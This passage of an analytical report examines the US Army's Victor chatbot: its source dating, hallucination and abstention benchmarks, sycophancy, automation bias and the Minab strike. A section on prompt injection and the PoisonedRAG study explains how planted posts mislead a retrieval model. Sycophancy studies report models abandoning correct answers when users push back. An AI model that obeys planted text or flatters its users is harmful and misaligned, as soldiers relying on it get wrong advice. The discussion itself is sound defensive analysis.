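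The easiest remedy is to show the date of every source and whether it is still current. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan military operations, cites a 2021 manual on risk analysis from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and notes in its reference list that a new edition replaced it in December 2023. Victor could add such notes automatically for manuals, because the Army keeps track of which editions are current. Unit reports are harder to label, because nobody formally withdraws a report when the enemy changes tactics. None of the legal or medical tests measures how many errors a visible date prevents, but it lets a knowledgeable reader spot an old source at once.

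When doctrine and a soldier's post disagree, their dates alone don't show which to follow. Suppose a manual tells drone crews to land when the battery falls to 20 percent, and a sergeant in Alaska posts that in deep cold the batteries fail suddenly at 35 percent, so crews there land at 40. The sergeant may have had a bad batch of batteries, the manual may be out of date, or both may be right at different temperatures. If both are right, a crew in deep cold could lose its drone by following a chatbot that always puts doctrine first, but a chatbot that always preferred the newest post would be no safer.

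VictorBot should probably give both the manual's rule, with its date, and the sergeant's observation, with the temperature and a note that nobody has validated the observation. This is more useful than a single number because the crew can see what they need to find out. Blending the two into an answer such as 30 percent would be the worst result, because neither source supports it.

Doctrine should prevail outright in some cases. If it limits who may approve jamming or sets a safe distance from explosives, a popular post can't override it. The case for recent experience is stronger with techniques, such as how to hide an antenna, because they depend on the enemy and the terrain. A ranking rule would therefore work better if it considered the kind of question as well as the kind of source.

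There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work. Park and colleagues added ten years of defense news and press releases to their training material because doctrine is authoritative but does not cover new developments. When their program wrote answers for training, it had to prioritize the passage the question was based on and use other passages only to support or clarify it. That passage could come from either doctrine or the news, so the rule did not rank doctrine first. They did not report how the rule affected accuracy.

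### How often models guess when they do not know

When the search fails, the reliability of the response depends on whether the model admits that it has no answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests a related behavior with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions. The test allows no tools, including retrieval, so models must answer from what they learned in training or decline, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows that the original instructions told models it was better to admit they did not know than to give a wrong answer.

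Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 50 percent therefore gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right, not half of all questions.

In November 2026, the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but only 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

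The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An approximate breakdown for four models can be calculated from that score and the other published figures. All figures are percentages, and one row doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |
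| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, and it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 even though it is slightly more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Gemini 4 Argon gets fewer than half the questions right but rarely gives a wrong answer. Fable may be the better choice for recalling facts from memory. VictorBot's facts are supposed to come from the Army's documents, so declining to answer when it lacks the facts matters more than broad general knowledge.

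If the search missed the right passage on 100 out of 1,000 questions and the models behaved as they did in this test, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer about 59 of those 100 questions wrongly and Gemini 4 Carbon about 11. It is a big assumption that the models would behave the same way, because Artificial Analysis does not test military subjects, and a model may be more likely to answer when it has a related but useless passage.

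General knowledge still has some value in a system that searches. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, argues that a model needs to understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. But it also suggests that models with modest knowledge and a low guessing rate may suit systems that pass questions to outside tools.

A small model can have a low rate. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, at 8 percent. The rate can also vary with a model's settings, as Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium. The Army has not named the models behind VictorBot, so nobody outside the project can look up their rates.

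### Declining, checking and expert review

Demir's own experiment is closer to what happens when retrieval fails. In each question, the model reads a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case and chooses which of five summaries describes what the earlier court decided. Demir added the option "none of these" to every question and, in 1,670 of the 5,314, replaced the right summary with one from another case. In those 1,670, the model saw several plausible summaries but no right one, much as VictorBot would if a soldier's question brought up five reports on the wrong equipment.

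Six ordinary language models still chose a wrong summary in 38 to 86 percent of those 1,670 questions. The models were inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting used the lowest level above none, so the best current models might do better. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong summary 30 percent of the time.

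Jev declined to answer 26 percent of the questions that had a right answer, while every ordinary model declined fewer than 8 percent of them. Compared with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious ordinary model, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices on questions with no right answer, but needlessly declined at least 660 more questions that had one.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If a wrong answer is k times as bad as a needless refusal, and the model has probability p of being right, the expected harm is k(1 − p) from answering and p from refusing. The model should therefore answer only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, it should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, it should answer only when it is at least 91 percent sure.

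Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research, and there is no obvious value for the Army. It should certainly vary by subject. A soldier who is needlessly refused an answer loses some time checking the forum or a manual, which is acceptable for a question about explosives but irritating for one about formatting a memo. The rule also works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate.

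Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting an answer from the best ordinary model only if a decision model chose the same option. The remaining questions went to a person for review. In medicine, *MedCite* (2025) describes a system that retrieves sources and assigns citations in several passes, which improved citation precision and recall over simpler methods. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes checking and correcting each claim in an answer separately. These checks can catch a misreading or a bad citation, but an accurate quotation from an outdated manual will still pass.

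Experts can catch that kind of mistake, as the Army's doctrine writers did when a model based a test question on an old manual. They can't review every answer before a soldier sees it, because that would turn the chatbot back into a help desk. Their time is better spent validating the posts VictorBot cites most often, reviewing a sample of its answers, and writing test questions with traps such as withdrawn procedures and reports from the wrong climate.

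Such a test does not need to be large. Das and colleagues checked their main results with 142 questions written by legal experts and found similar trends. If a system's true error rate were 20 percent, a test of that size would usually measure it to within about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that fails on a fifth of questions from one that fails on half, but not to choose between two good systems.

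## Flattery, over-reliance and tampering

The warnings that followed the April report on Victor were mostly about situations that a test with prepared questions doesn't cover, in which people argue with the chatbot, rely on it in a hurry or try to deceive it.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of answers, and people often like being told they are right.

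Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was concerned about how a model's flattery could affect intelligence analysis. An analyst might suspect that an enemy brigade is about to attack from the north and ask a model for the evidence. An agreeable model would collect the reports that support this and ignore those that point to a withdrawal. The analyst would then have a well-written case for an untested belief. Semafor reported the concern more broadly, as one about high-stakes combat.

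*SycEval*, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues at Stanford University, measured a simple form of sycophancy by disputing the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases. In 44 percent of all cases they went from a wrong answer to a correct one, and in about 15 percent from a correct answer to a wrong one. Changes from correct to wrong were most common when the objection included a citation. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are out of date, but the finding about citations is worth testing on VictorBot because its users will sometimes object by quoting a manual, which may be an old edition.

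Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice in another 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who used an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. They also rated the agreeable answers higher and trusted the model more. If Victor's vendor tuned VictorBot on soldiers' ratings alone, the chatbot could become more popular and less accurate.

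These results carry over only partly to questions about equipment. A soldier who asks which cable fits an antenna has no preferred answer, and will discover a wrong one when the cable doesn't fit. VictorBot should also have a manual or report to draw on, which is a firmer basis for an answer than the user's opinion.

Many practical questions reveal the answer the soldier wants. A tired crew may ask whether it can skip testing a jammer that worked last week. If VictorBot wrongly says yes, the crew saves an hour but may not discover that the jammer is faulty until a drone gets through. Sycophancy is therefore most dangerous with equipment whose faults stay hidden until somebody needs it, which includes much of the equipment used in electromagnetic warfare.

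The Army also plans to use Victor for something closer to Scharre's example. According to AFCEA, Paul Reese said in August that the system would flag when a significant share of the force was not following doctrine, and that this might lead to changes in the manuals. An officer who already dislikes a manual could ask a leading question and receive a set of reports that support that view. The officer should at least ask for the evidence against it, and VictorBot could include that evidence without being asked.

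Sycophancy is easy to measure. Testers could ask each question in a neutral form, then again with a hint at a wrong answer. If VictorBot got 90 of 100 questions right in neutral form but only 75 with the misleading hint, sycophancy would have turned at least 15 right answers into wrong ones. Testers could repeat the test after several rounds of disagreement, since a model may keep its answer at first and change it later.

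### Automation bias

A soldier may mistake a sycophantic answer for independent confirmation when the chatbot has only repeated the soldier's own guess. This adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Armies have long experience of over-reliance on older machines. In 2003, faults in the automated systems of Patriot air defense missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews had got used to leaving the system on its automatic settings. Distrusting a system when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be worse. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

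Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Kahn is the Georgetown researcher who thought the Army might later hire a large AI company.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane in a picture was friendly or hostile, using features such as its wing and tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

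Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because these rates don't separate people who were misled from people who sensibly changed their answer after correct advice. Few participants were at the expert end. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI fully right.

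Two smaller results may be more useful to the Army. People relied more on the advice when the picture was harder, and less when they had done well in the practice rounds. A soldier who is new to jammers and has a difficult question is in the situation where people rely on a machine most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main comparison used the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide.

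| Result | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were misled less than half as often as the public, which is encouraging, but it is unclear whether their training was the reason. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT. They also all attended one selective American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and did barely better than chance in practice.

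The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, and several other differences. Background in AI made no significant difference in that analysis, so the cadets' lessons about AI may not explain their better results. Their general military training or the way the academy selects them could. An experiment that gave half of a class extra training and compared the two halves would provide better evidence about the effect of training than either survey.

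Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The analysis has about as many rounds as one would expect if it covered all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the participant had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it said the adviser was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This supports labeling VictorBot's sources as validated or unvalidated, because at least some future officers would probably pay attention to the labels.

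The experiment did not test the other form of automation bias, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. That error may be the more likely one with VictorBot, as in the case of the supply officer who got no warning about fiber-optic drones.

### Why a better chatbot gets less checking

Greater accuracy can make automation bias worse. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The consistently accurate aid gave them less reason to stay alert.

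A more accurate chatbot can be safer even if soldiers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and soldiers catch half of the mistakes, 5 get through. If a better model gets 4 wrong and soldiers catch only one, 3 get through. But each of the better model's mistakes is more likely to get through, so the Army can't count on soldiers to catch a rare dangerous one.

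The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favorably. A link that opens a 200-page manual on its first page is therefore a poor safeguard for VictorBot. The link should open the exact paragraph, and the answer should display the sentence it relies on, so that soldiers can check it in a few seconds.

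Few soldiers will have even those few seconds in a firefight. In its statement, the U.S. Army promises "instant answers" and describes leaders making split-second decisions under extreme pressure, when they are least likely to check. It also mentions preparing for training and planning operations, which are much better uses because a planner can read the source, call the unit that wrote it and try the method before anyone depends on it.

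### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent dispute about over-reliance concerns a missile strike on a school. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, at least one U.S. missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, about 120 of them children.

Victor was not involved. The U.S. military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system at the time.

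Early reports mostly blamed people rather than technology. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought human error more likely than a failure of new technology. Just Security described a preliminary inquiry that traced the strike to outdated coding of the target. Investigators were still considering whether people, an AI-assisted system or both had caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officials and others who knew about the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list for years, and that analysts had missed new walls, a separate entrance and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

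Later reports described how warning signs were missed or ignored. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report, citing three sources, that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

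In September, AI was again reported as a cause of the strike on the Iranian school. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had both contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on the same review, which also named staffing cuts. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, because over-reliance on AI was one of several causes.

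These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended while the people using it trusted its data too much and moved too fast to check it. A school could have entered the target list through human error years earlier and stayed there partly because of that trust. But the evidence for over-reliance comes from officials describing an unpublished review. AP (2026) noted in July that the government had not released the findings or directly accepted blame, and Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished in late November.

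In the best-documented failure, the analyst's note was in a disconnected tool. Victor is supposed to prevent this kind of failure in its own field. Connecting databases would help, but it could also make soldiers less likely to suspect that something is missing. If Victor connects 1,590 of 1,600 databases, a soldier will reasonably assume that it has searched everything. Victor should show which collections it searched and when it last updated them.

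Minab also shows the limits of keeping a human in charge. Several people reviewed the building, but reviewers who look at the same outdated entry are likely to reach the same conclusion. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public maps and flag differences for a person to examine. For dangerous tasks, VictorBot's users need a similar outside check, such as a call to a specialist or a trial on the range.

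### Text that misleads the model

The sources discussed so far were written in good faith, even when they were wrong or old. Someone could also write a source to mislead the chatbot.

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. In a harmless example, Alex Miller put a note on LinkedIn asking bots to write a haiku, and some sent one. Their owners had presumably told them to write to people on the site, but the bots also followed the instruction in the note.

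A forum post could contain a harmful instruction, such as telling the model to ignore other sources on a subject. It could also describe a bad procedure convincingly without giving the model any instruction. The second kind is harder to detect because it looks like any other lesson. It also requires no technical trick, since the model is supposed to use the posts it finds.

An attacker may need very little text to change a retrieval system's answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 study, Zou and colleagues added five false passages for each question they targeted to collections of millions, and the systems gave the false answer the researchers had chosen about 90 percent of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model receives only the passages that best match the question. However, the researchers could add whatever they liked to the collection, which should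 be much harder on an Army platform.

Verified accounts are the best first defense. If everyone has to log in with military credentials, an outsider can't register and post, and an insider who posts something false does so under their own name. Logins won't stop someone using a stolen account or a soldier willing to take the risk. Victor will also contain reports copied from other databases, some written long before anyone worried about chatbots reading them.

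Moderators could read posts before VictorBot uses them, but at three minutes each, 2,000 posts a day would take 100 hours to read, or about a dozen full-time staff. The Army could adapt the process behind its Quick-Fire dashboard. According to the U.S. Army, specialist centers deliver the finished lessons for that dashboard. People could discuss a new post on the Victor forum immediately, but VictorBot would not use it in answers on dangerous subjects until a specialist had approved it. This would delay urgent information, and a warning about a new enemy drone may be most valuable on its first day. VictorBot could still show such a warning separately, marked as unconfirmed.

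Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes another Army platform, Next Generation Command and Control, which joins more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. The Army scans the applications' code before and after installation. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. Victor could similarly isolate a post that addresses an AI model directly, or several accounts that post nearly identical advice, while investigators check them. A single plausible lie would probably get through because it wouldn't look unusual.

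Developers can also label retrieved passages as reference material and train the model not to follow commands inside them. This reduces prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it, and it doesn't prevent false advice. The Army should therefore record which passages went into each answer, so that when a moderator finds a false post, Victor could warn every soldier who received advice based on it.

### What harmless posts reveal together

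Victor could give away secrets even if every post on it were true and unclassified, because details that seem harmless can reveal sensitive information when combined. In January 2018, people noticed that a public map from the fitness app Strava outlined military bases in remote places. The map combined many users' routes, including soldiers' runs that would have attracted little attention individually.

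A 2009 U.S. executive order allows the government to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because it makes a new compilation every time somebody asks a question.

Three soldiers in the same brigade might post separate questions on Victor about storing batteries in extreme cold, unloading trucks at a small port, and a radio that an ally uses. Each post is harmless, but together they suggest where the brigade is going. The profiles that Reese described could reveal it even sooner. If several hundred soldiers changed the theater in their profiles in the same week, anyone who could see them would know about the deployment.

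Victor is supposed to collect the mistakes that units make and identify where much of the force departs from doctrine. The Army needs a summary of these weaknesses to fix them, but the summary would be just as useful to an enemy, and an intruder with one working account could ask for it.

Ordinary permissions don't solve this, because the user may be entitled to read every passage in the answer. Removing unit names, which the Army's rules already require for published lessons, would help. But the place, date and equipment often identify a unit anyway, and a lesson without those details is much less useful. It might be better to let most soldiers ask about a technique, but let only a small group of analysts ask questions that compare units or summarize weaknesses across the force. Victor could also alert security staff when an account asks about many units in a short time.

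None of these measures works perfectly on personal phones, which soldiers lose and which other apps can track. The Army could limit the damage by not storing answers on the phone and by making accounts easy to shut down.

### Agents

Scharre also pointed out that AI agents, which can act on a network, create further security problems. If a planted post misleads a chatbot that only answers questions, it gives a bad answer, and a person still decides whether to act on it. An agent that reads the same post might send a file, change a record or start another program before anybody notices, and the more permissions it has, the more damage it could do.

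The Army has not announced any agents for Victor. Its August statement describes a system that answers questions and brings soldiers relevant material. AFCEA quotes Reese as saying that people would decide what the Army should change. VictorBot might run several searches on its own for one question, which is mildly agent-like, but searching doesn't alter anything.

Other parts of the Army are already using agents. Army Cyber Command has a team of about ten people, Task Force Lexington, building and training them for work ranging from staff processes to hunting for threats on the Pentagon's network, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's leader, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still supervised all of this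 work, but that headquarters was deciding week by week "what we should let them do on their own." Salesforce, a business software company, said in August that the Army's personnel command had approved its agents for work with sensitive information, according to *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026).

If VictorBot could also turn a soldier's notes into a report and file it in the archive, a planted post could influence the report, and later searches could find that report under another soldier's name. If the Army adds such a feature, VictorBot should prepare a draft and leave the filing to the soldier.

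## Testing with soldiers and the planned release

On August 5, 2026, the U.S. Army announced that a first group of soldiers and civilian staff had begun testing Victor. The statement describes a mobile application that connects the Army's existing systems instead of replacing them, so that a soldier can get one combined answer without searching each system. The team planned to act on the group's feedback, add several upgrades and release Victor to the force in the fall. (Camden's headline made this sound like the release itself, although the article explained that only a pilot group had the application.)

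Paul Reese spoke later that month at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia. According to AFCEA, he said the Army had identified over 1,600 databases with material for Victor, would start loading them that week and planned to begin releasing the tool in October.

The first testers therefore had the application before the Army started loading those databases. They could find out whether it was easy to use and whether its answers made sense, but not whether it could find one good report among the contents of 1,600 databases. Finding the right passage is harder in a larger collection because more passages resemble it. Reese described people "working through some of the user experience."

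The testers came from operational units and the Army's specialist centers. The specialists are a good choice for catching wrong answers because they know their subjects. The Army also called the testers "innovators", which suggests they like new technology and will put up with its faults. A lieutenant who has never set up a jammer may ask vaguer questions and give up sooner. A second round with ordinary platoons, after the loading, would give better evidence of how Victor will work in practice. The Army has not published the size of the first group or what it found.

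### From 500 repositories to 1,600 databases

In April, Alex Miller said more than 500 repositories had already gone into the system. Reese's account, given four months later, seems to describe an earlier stage of the same job.

Reese may have meant that the Army was starting on only the rest of the list, which would be about 1,100 collections if 500 were already in the system. But AFCEA's report of the talk does not mention any already loaded.

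It seems somewhat more likely that Miller's prototype and the August application were separate installations. Torch's contract began on January 30, so the version Miller showed in early April was either a very early build or built by someone else. In August, Combined Arms Command was still "configuring" the application, and a new installation would start empty. The two officials may also have counted different things, and a demonstration needs only a sample of files from each repository.

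Many of the databases probably overlap, so a high count doesn't guarantee a wide range of material. For example, a battalion that writes a report on jamming in a forest might keep a copy on its own site, send one to the joint lessons database and upload a third to Quick-Fire, the lessons dashboard that the Army built before Victor. If Victor loads all three, a soldier may see three citations and assume that three units agree.

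Copied observations could also create false trends, because a trend requires observations from different sources. Victor therefore has to detect copies before anyone uses it to look for trends. Software can easily detect identical files, but shortened or reworded copies are harder to detect, and AI makes them more common. According to the U.S. Army, Quick-Fire could generate summaries and after-action reports automatically by mid-2025.

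Quick-Fire also did much of what the Army now promises from Victor. It answered questions in ordinary language, linked to the documents it cited and searched video. Its phone functions were offline in 2025, but its developers planned a mobile app for early 2026. They wanted Quick-Fire to supply the lessons for HAVOC, a larger data environment under development at Fort Leavenworth, by summer 2026. Victor reached its first testers that same summer.

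Neither the published plans for Quick-Fire nor the August statement on Victor mentions the other system. Since Victor is supposed to connect existing systems, Quick-Fire may become one of its sources. If both keep answering questions, soldiers could get different answers from the same archive.

### Answers for a particular place

The soldier profiles that Reese described would update when someone transferred to another theater, but it is unclear how. The soldier could enter the new theater by hand, which people forget to do. Victor could take it from personnel records, but those may not show that someone is away on a three-week exercise. Or the soldier's phone could report its location, which would be more accurate but also more dangerous if the data leaked.

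Soldiers often need lessons about where they are going rather than where they are. A company in Texas with orders for Poland needs lessons from Poland before it leaves, while it has time to practice and pack different equipment. If Victor tailored its answers only to soldiers' current location, the company would get advice on heat and dust until it arrived in Poland. The profile should include the soldier's destination, or soldiers should be able to choose a place for each question.

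The U.S. Army's two examples of users are a squad leader in the motor pool, where a unit keeps its vehicles, and a company commander in the field. The squad leader probably has a good connection, but the commander may have none, or may have ordered everyone to switch off their phones to avoid detection by the enemy. The Army has not explained what Victor would do in either case. Heininger (2025) wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that there were "no algorithms in foxholes – yet."

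Reese mentioned a "mesh network" that would let soldiers share information across the force. He may have meant this only as a figure of speech, because he was contrasting it with "stovepipes", the Army's word for offices that don't share information. In a literal mesh network, devices pass data to one another, which could help units with poor connections.

### Using Victor to revise doctrine

Reese also described using Victor to flag doctrine that much of the force was not following. People would then decide whether to change it, and how fast. Reese wanted to do the same for training courses and officer education, and to include observations from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon.

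The Army has not published a method. Presumably a language model would read each report, identify the procedure the unit was carrying out, find the matching paragraph in a manual and judge whether the unit had followed it. The software would then count the departures. If the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of reports from units that followed the manual, 1,000 such reports would produce 50 false alarms. An expert should therefore read a sample of the flagged reports before anyone acts on the total.

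Suppose a manual tells battalions to move their command post once a day, but 60 of 100 reports, correctly counted, describe moving it every few hours. The manual may be out of date, perhaps because enemy drones now find a command post within hours. Army commanders made this kind of complaint about the manuals in 2009.

Widespread departures from doctrine can also mean that units are badly trained. In the 1990s, GAO's auditors saw units repeat the same mistakes. If the Army had rewritten its doctrine because these mistakes were common, it would have put them into the manuals.

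Some departures from the manual don't mean that the unit or the manual is wrong. Much of doctrine is guidance that commanders are expected to adapt, and the U.S. Army (2026) reported from a meeting of armored-force leaders that it was trying to balance standard practice with commanders' flexibility. A battalion that moves its command post more often on open ground and less often in a forest may be using the manual as intended. Other units may depart from it because they lack the trucks or people to follow it.

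The count is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If most of the officers can't describe the manual's rule, the problem is probably training. If they know the rule and moved anyway, the next question is whether their command posts survived longer. That comparison could mislead, because better units may both move more often and hide more skillfully. The Army could get a clearer answer at its training centers by assigning some battalions to follow the manual and others to move every few hours, against the same opponent.

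The reports may also be a poor sample of what units do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units depart from a procedure. Half of them report it because something unusual happened, while only 5 percent of the other 900 report that they followed the manual. Victor would then receive 50 reports of departures and 45 of ordinary practice, so more than half the reports would describe something only a tenth of the units did.

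In general, if d is the true share of units that depart from doctrine, a is the chance that such a unit files a report and b is the chance that any other unit does, the share of departures in the reports is:

da / (da + (1 − d)b)

This equals d only when a and b are equal, or when every unit departs or none does. It can also be lower than d. If 60 percent of units depart from doctrine but only 5 percent of those admit it, while 20 percent of the rest file reports, departures will make up 27 percent of the reports.

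More databases won't fix this if they all depend on units choosing to write. Reports from the training centers would be better, because observers there write down what they see and the units don't choose what gets recorded. The training centers have their own limits, since American soldiers play the enemy. Quick-Fire's developers planned to add the observers' reports, along with after action reviews and video.

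Once many soldiers use Victor, its advice will affect what it measures. If VictorBot recommends a sergeant's new method, units will try it and report it, and Victor may then flag a widespread departure from doctrine that its own advice helped cause. The Army could check for this by recording which units received the advice and looking separately at those that didn't.

The two uses of Victor may also conflict. Soldiers will write more honestly about shortcuts and mistakes when writing for other soldiers than when they expect headquarters to count their departures from the manual. The Army could leave out unit names, as it does in published lessons, because doctrine writers rarely need them. They need to know how many units depart from a manual and under what conditions.

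### The October release

Web and news searches on December 6, 2026 found no announcement that the Army had released Victor. None of the press releases that the U.S. Army (2026) published from September 2 to October 29 covers Victor. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the list of press releases ends before November and Combined Arms Command could have announced a release under its own name, as it did with the August statement.

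The Army may have released Victor quietly. Reese spoke of beginning the release in October, which could mean adding one group of users at a time and emailing each group, with no publicity. Or the release may be late. The target published in August was only "this fall", which lasts until December 21, so the Army could miss October and still meet it.

The schedule was tight. If loading began in mid-August and the Army wanted all 1,600 databases in place by the end of October, it had to load about 150 a week, or 30 every working day. Copying the files might be quick, but getting permission from each owner, removing duplicates and labeling old manuals would take longer. The Army could sensibly have started with the main collections and added the rest later, in which case early users would have had a Victor with far fewer than 1,600 databases.

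New Army software also has to pass a cybersecurity review. On October 25 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, which is supposed to speed up the adoption of commercial software and simplify this review. No public source connects the project with Victor or reports how far Victor's review has progressed.

Anyone with access could test how current Victor is by asking VictorBot about *How the Army Fights*, the new guidance on operations that the Army released on October 7. If VictorBot can't find it, or answers from older guidance without mentioning the new release, Victor's collection is already out of date.

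### The contract and what it pays for

The award notice published on February 26 names Torch.AI as the contractor for Victor, according to HigherGov's *Victor* (2026). Brian Weaver founded the company in 2017 to help defense and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Buzzsprout's *Brian Weaver*. The Army's August statement and AFCEA's report on Reese's talk do not mention Torch.AI.

Judging by the contract, Torch is probably adapting software it already had, with custom work to connect the Army's databases, rather than building a new product. ClearanceJobs lists the first year's money as operation and maintenance funds, which usually pay for running things, not developing them. HigherGov's *W900KK26CA008* (2026) puts the software in the category "commercially available", but it also files the work under an industry code for custom programming and shows no use of the procedures for buying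 commercial items. If Torch is adapting its own software, Victor is less of a homemade system than talk of the Army building its own chatbot implies.

It is also unclear what the Army could keep if it left Torch. HigherGov describes the purchase as software as a service and gives it a matching product code. BidPulsar's *VICTOR*, a copy of the award notice, has a different code, for software with a permanent license, which would let the Army keep running the program after the contract ended. The notice has no description or attachments to settle the question. Its code may be a clerical choice, and the official description is the better guide.

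The contract has a fixed price. After the $12 million first year, the four optional years would cost an average of about $8 million each. The higher price for the first year would make sense if it includes the setup. HigherGov estimates that the contract supports an average of 47 full-time jobs, but it probably calculated this from the price rather than counting Torch's staff.

Victor's value for money depends on how many people use it, and the Army has published no user numbers. At $8 million a year, the contract would cost $1,600 per user annually if 5,000 people used Victor regularly, or $40 if 200,000 did. The full cost, including the Army's own staff, will be higher.

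A fixed price normally protects the Army if the agreed work takes longer than Torch expected, but not if the scope of the work grows. The published records don't show whether the contract covers 500 databases or 1,600, or how many users it allows. They also don't give a classification level. The August statement calls the platform "secure", a word that applies to systems at any classification level.

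The first contract period ends on January 29, 2027, less than eight weeks after the December search. If release began at the end of October, the Army would have about three months of data from wider use before deciding whether to pay for a second year. The Army will have to decide with only the test group's results if release is delayed past January.

### New leaders and busy units

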